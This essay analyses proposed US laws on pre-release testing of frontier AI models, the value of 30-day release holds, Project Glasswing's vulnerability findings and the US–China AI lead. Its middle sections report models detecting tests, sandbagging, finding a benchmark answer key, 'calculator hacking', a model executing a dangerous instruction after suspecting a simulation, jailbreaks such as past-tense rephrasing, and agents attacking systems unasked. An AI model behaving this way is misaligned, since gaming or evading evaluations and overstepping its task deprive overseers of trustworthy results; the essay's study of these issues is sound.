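Obernolte's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, would rely on private auditors. Larger developers would have heavier duties, including planning how to manage severe risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what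 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a larger package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December one of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan's version would leave stricter state laws in force and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

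The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, deals with models that are already running. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable. As of mid-September, Congress had not acted on the bill, and the House was about to leave for the midterm campaign.

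A shutdown order would do little once a model's weights are public, which is a reason to test open-weight models in particular before release.

The proposal closest to a full testing system is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them, and again before deploying substantially changed versions. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

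This bill addresses several weaknesses in the earlier designs. The government would do the testing, and the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency ran out of time. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the NSA because they lack its capacity and security clearances. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

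Lawmakers often attach technology measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The fiscal year 2027 version was still under negotiation in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Lau and colleagues describe the push to add chip export controls to the bill but do not mention a clause on testing before release. Negotiators could still add one.

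Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and sponsors who want compulsory testing will have to reintroduce their bills.

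## Does the foreign threat justify testing before release?

Supporters of compulsory testing often point to foreign governments. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require testers to assess the risk of weaponisation by a foreign adversary. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory tests in July 2026, while Washington was debating how to respond to China's Kimi K3 (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Officials gave a similar reason for the June order against Anthropic. The US official Jacob Helberg said the government had briefly curbed foreign access to Fable and Mythos to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

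AI developers also argue for testing before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and says the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that does "not meet high standards of safety". He says Mythos Preview proves that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Some of these dangers would matter even if the United States had no foreign adversaries, so the foreign threat has to be weighed separately from the rest of Amodei's case.

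The argument from the foreign threat needs four premises:

1. Hostile states will use American models once companies release them.
2. Tests can reveal beforehand how much uplift a model would give those states.
3. Someone can do something useful with that knowledge before the release.
4. The gain is greater than the cost, including any loss of the American lead over China.

If any of these is false, testing needs some other justification.

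### What hostile states gain from a new model

Hostile states use American models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have banned accounts for this. But testing before release only helps if a new model gives those states something they couldn't get from the models already on sale. Nearly all the misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its older models, and much of it was surveillance and propaganda. A test for hacking or weapons skills would not have flagged a model's ability to do that kind of work, such as compiling files on Catholic cardinals.

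That record may understate what states do with the newest models, because Fable 5 had been on the market for only about three months when Anthropic published its report, and careful users may have escaped notice. Still, the premise is much better supported for cyber operations than for other uses. Models' hacking ability jumped between generations in the spring and summer of 2026, so an intelligence service that was content with an older model for translation would have a reason to want the new one for hacking.

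### Measuring uplift

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to measure how much a model could help an attacker. Automated tests give the model set tasks. They can cover a wide range cheaply, but they imitate the back-and-forth of a real attack poorly. Expert red teams probe the model by hand. In an uplift trial, testers compare the results of people who attempt a task with the model and others who attempt it without.

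A trial in March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley compared novices using several leading models with novices using ordinary internet search, on tasks that tested their knowledge of biosecurity. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model could turn an amateur into a threat, but it is much less useful for assessing the threat from a military intelligence service, because its staff are not amateurs.

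Critics can therefore object that a hostile state may already have the skill, and this objection is serious for the best Russian and Chinese hacking units. It is weaker for governments with money but few specialists, such as Mali's, whose interception system was largely the work of one consultant using Claude. Even an expert unit might use a model to attack a hundred targets in the time it now spends on five. To measure that, testers would have to run the trial with professional hackers and count how many targets each group attacked. Companies often neglect this kind of study for cyber offence, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

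### Do test results predict what happens after release?

The best data on this question concern models' own misbehaviour, such as deceiving users, rather than misuse by states. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that OpenAI used on its GPT-5 series. One used a standard set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the other, the unreleased model was given the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and wrote the next reply.

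The researchers then checked the predictions against about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the standard prompts had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated conversations were right 92% of the time on the same categories. But they greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would commit one form of cheating, "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

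This method would probably do worse at predicting use by foreign spies. Williams and colleagues left out traffic from OpenAI's programming tool and from customers who connect their own software to its models, the services a hacker would be most likely to use. They also set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 3 in every 100,000 conversations. A hacking unit of twenty people would be far rarer than that among ChatGPT's users but could still do a lot of damage.

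Tests also miss weaknesses in safeguards. Government testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, yet Amazon reported a way round its filters two days after the launch. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says the model went live on Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the weakness was, so the episode shows only that thorough tests can miss a jailbreak. Small changes in wording can defeat safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

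### Models that recognise a test

A further difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by UK AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each of the three American companies' families scored highest in that family.

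Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked to look for one. The evidence is mixed on whether models also do this unprompted and act on it. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on hazardous tasks. The model acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the more obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked more like tests. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation in which refusing might be correct, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

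A misuse test could make a model look safer than it is if the model refuses more often than it would for a real attacker, or performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Cheating can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and found the answer key. The paper recommends that developers narrow their safety claims where they know a model behaves differently in tests and in real use.

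Tests are therefore more reliable when they find a dangerous ability than when they don't. If a model breaks into a fully updated browser during testing, it has that ability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails, the testers may have set it up badly, it may have held back, or a more patient attacker might have succeeded with it. The case for testing before release still holds, as long as officials treat a bad result as a reason to act and don't treat a good one as proof of safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises Executive Order 14409 for setting up a government benchmark of dangerous ability. Such a benchmark is better suited to identifying dangerous models than to showing that a model is safe.

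### What a 30-day hold buys

Suppose tests show that a new American model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the government holds it back for 30 days, the longest early-access period in the executive order. Suppose also that rivals working independently match the model 150 days after it is ready, a lag within the range of published estimates.

Without the hold, there are 150 days in which the American model is the only one that offers this ability. With it, attackers can't use the model until day 30, and rivals still catch up on day 150, so 120 days remain:

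share of the period removed = 30 / 150 = 1/5

That is an upper limit, because the model's safeguards would have stopped some attackers anyway. If rivals needed only 90 days, the same hold would remove a third of the period, and if they needed 270 days, a ninth. Defenders get 30 days in every case, and the value of the hold depends mostly on how they use that time.

To see how much, imagine that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders start repairing them on day 0 whether or not there is a hold. Exposure can be counted in flaw-days, meaning one unrepaired flaw for one day on which attackers have the model. If defenders fix five flaws a day, 250 are left on day 150. Without a hold, the average over the 150 days is 625 unrepaired flaws:

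625 × 150 = 93,750 flaw-days

With the hold, attackers start on day 30, when 850 flaws are left. The average from then until day 150 is 550:

550 × 120 = 66,000 flaw-days

The hold removes 20% of the days but about 30% of the exposure, because exposure is highest in the first days. The table shows the same calculation for other repair rates.

| Flaws fixed per day | Flaws left on day 30 | Exposure removed by the hold |
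|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 850 | 30% |
| 20 | 400 | 84% |

A hold helps in this way only if the people who repair software have the model, or at least its findings. Under the executive order, officials get the model first. If they share neither the model nor its findings for the full 30 days, the repair rate for most software will be close to zero.

### Mythos Preview as a test case

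Anthropic voluntarily tried something similar with Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model was too good at hacking for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported early results on 22 May, saying that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

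Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which is often the work of a few volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

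That is 14% in about six and a half weeks. At that rate, the example above would have about three repairs a day, and a 30-day hold would remove about a quarter of the exposure. The comparison is rough because Anthropic had sent many of the reports only recently, which makes the maintainers look slower than they were. Anthropic also expected many more repairs within its usual 90-day disclosure period.

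In June, Anthropic widened the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote there that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new filters.

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of them were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that these figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches. That is one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws, although a single patch can repair several.

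VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. The company, which sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and maintainers had fixed just 15 more. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in many other products, had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor.

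These accounts are compatible, because VulnCheck examined only open-source software and most of the partners' repairs were in their own products. The ledger also seems incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of repairs in the ledger. Checking the findings was still a bottleneck, as both sides agree. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the model produced findings faster than people could check them.

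VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure could equally mean that the programme worked, since defenders may have repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

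The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would settle the question. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, but that benchmark measures attacks on known flaws, and Schneier was writing about finding new ones.

While Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on general sale, and GPT-5.5 did better on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles. Voluntarily holding back one model does much less good if a competitor sells a similar one, which is an argument for applying the same rule to every American developer.

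Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests, became free to download in late August, about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So defenders had close to the 150 days in the example. The big companies used that time well, but in open-source software, Anthropic's ledger showed only 202 repairs out of 26,153 findings on 8 September. At that rate, another month would have made little difference. More people to check reports and write patches would have helped more, and Anthropic is now supporting Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers with this work.

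Defenders can patch software flaws while a model's release is on hold, but they have nothing to patch when an army uses a model to translate intercepted calls or a police unit uses one to watch dissidents. For those uses, the only useful steps before release are to improve the safeguards and the checks on customers.

### If rivals copy the released model

In the example, rivals work independently. If they instead learn by distilling American models, holding a model back for testing delays them too, because they can't query an unreleased model.

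Suppose rivals depend entirely on copying and need 150 days after a model's release to match it. A 30-day hold on the release would then delay their matching model from day 150 to day 180. If only half their progress depends on copying, the hold would delay it to day 165.

| | No hold | Hold, rivals independent | Hold, rivals half dependent | Hold, rivals fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American release | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
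| Rivals match it | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 165 | Day 180 |
| Only the American model offers the ability | 150 days | 120 days | 135 days | 150 days |

If rivals depend entirely on copying the American model, a hold postpones the period in which only that model offers the ability by 30 days, instead of shortening it. Defenders gain only a delay unless they use the time. If they fix five flaws a day, exposure to the American model falls by 24%, and 100 flaws remain when the rival model arrives instead of 250. When rivals are independent, 250 remain on that day with or without a hold. A hold is therefore more useful against the rival's model when the rival relies on copying, which matters a great deal if the rival publishes its weights.

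ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the truth is near the middle of the table. It estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow the Americans. It concludes that holding models back for testing would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. The estimate relies heavily on the Institute for Progress' work on distillation, so it isn't independent support for that work.

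A hold would interrupt only some of what Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk also counts stolen secrets, research ideas that spread by word of mouth, and training material that vendors sell cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it. None of these depends on a model's release. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the protections last, rivals will depend less on each release, and a hold will delay them less.

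### Tests that do not bind foreign developers

No American law can make Chinese developers such as Zhipu or Moonshot submit a model for testing before they release it, and foreign developers may do less testing themselves. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations. Critics conclude that compulsory testing would burden American companies, while adversaries could still use any model released in China.

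The objection that China will soon match American models is strongest against a permanent ban. If the US government permanently blocked an American model and a Chinese company published an equal one five months later, foreign hackers would have its abilities, and American hospitals could get them only from China. The objection is much weaker against a short hold, because defenders would have months to prepare before the Chinese model arrived. Testing the best American model also gives the government the earliest available warning of what Chinese models will soon be able to do. Without the test, it would find out later, perhaps through an attack.

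Testers can also sometimes examine foreign models before release. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Although they could not have stopped the publication, they could tell defenders what to expect.

Amodei wants the same compulsory tests for open and closed models. In July dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, urged Washington not to restrict open models, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble its Chinese competitors. Shepard and Eastland report that Amodei denied the accusation and said Anthropic had never supported a ban. Each of these companies would profit from the policy it recommends, so their motives don't help much in choosing between the policies.

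### How large a lead is enough?

Officials' main worry about testing before release is that it would shrink the lead over China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, called on developers to slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But the essay also set a limit: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states. Amodei argues that Chinese projects will overtake democracies that slow down by more than this lead, and therefore wants to keep it as large as possible through chip controls and measures against distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",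 partly for the same reason.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replies that nobody ever judges the lead large enough. When Qian visited Washington, several people said that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer. Benchmarks have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, yet Americans have kept describing China as catching up or about to win.

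Qian thinks this is because people also count other Chinese advantages, most of which matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack advanced chips. Some well-known Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian argues that if fear of China doesn't depend on the size of the gap, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent excuse for not regulating.

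The administration's conduct suggests that it has no particular lead over China in mind. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Trump attacked Amodei's call to slow down and shares the aim of keeping China behind, but was still willing to sell it H200 chips. A government with a particular lead in mind would find it easier to say how many chips it could sell China without losing that lead.

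Amodei's position also serves Anthropic's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on Chinese competitors would help Anthropic whether or not anyone slowed down. Karpf does agree with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

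Amodei's limit is logically hard to dispute. A country six months ahead can slow down by up to six months without losing first place, but no more unless its rivals slow down too. Under this limit, a country can slow down without first deciding that its lead is large enough. Qian's criticism applies to the further aim of making the lead "as large as possible", which gives lawmakers no way to tell when to stop widening the lead and start using it.

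This dispute matters much less for testing than for a general slowdown, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. If every model is held for 30 days, each is released 30 days late, but the delays don't accumulate. Even on the shortest published estimate of the Chinese lag, about three months, the American model would still reach the market first after a 30-day hold, though the developer would lose a month of sales and its customers a month of use. A nine-month review, which the full procedure in S. 5616 could require, would exceed almost every estimate of the lag, and Qian's question would then need an answer.

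Anthropic has come closer than most to saying how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. In its account of how the competition might look in 2028, the good outcome is an American lead of 12 to 24 months, two to four times the gap that ChinaTalk estimates today. But Anthropic offered that figure as a goal for export policy, and did not say that the United States could slow down once it reached that lead.
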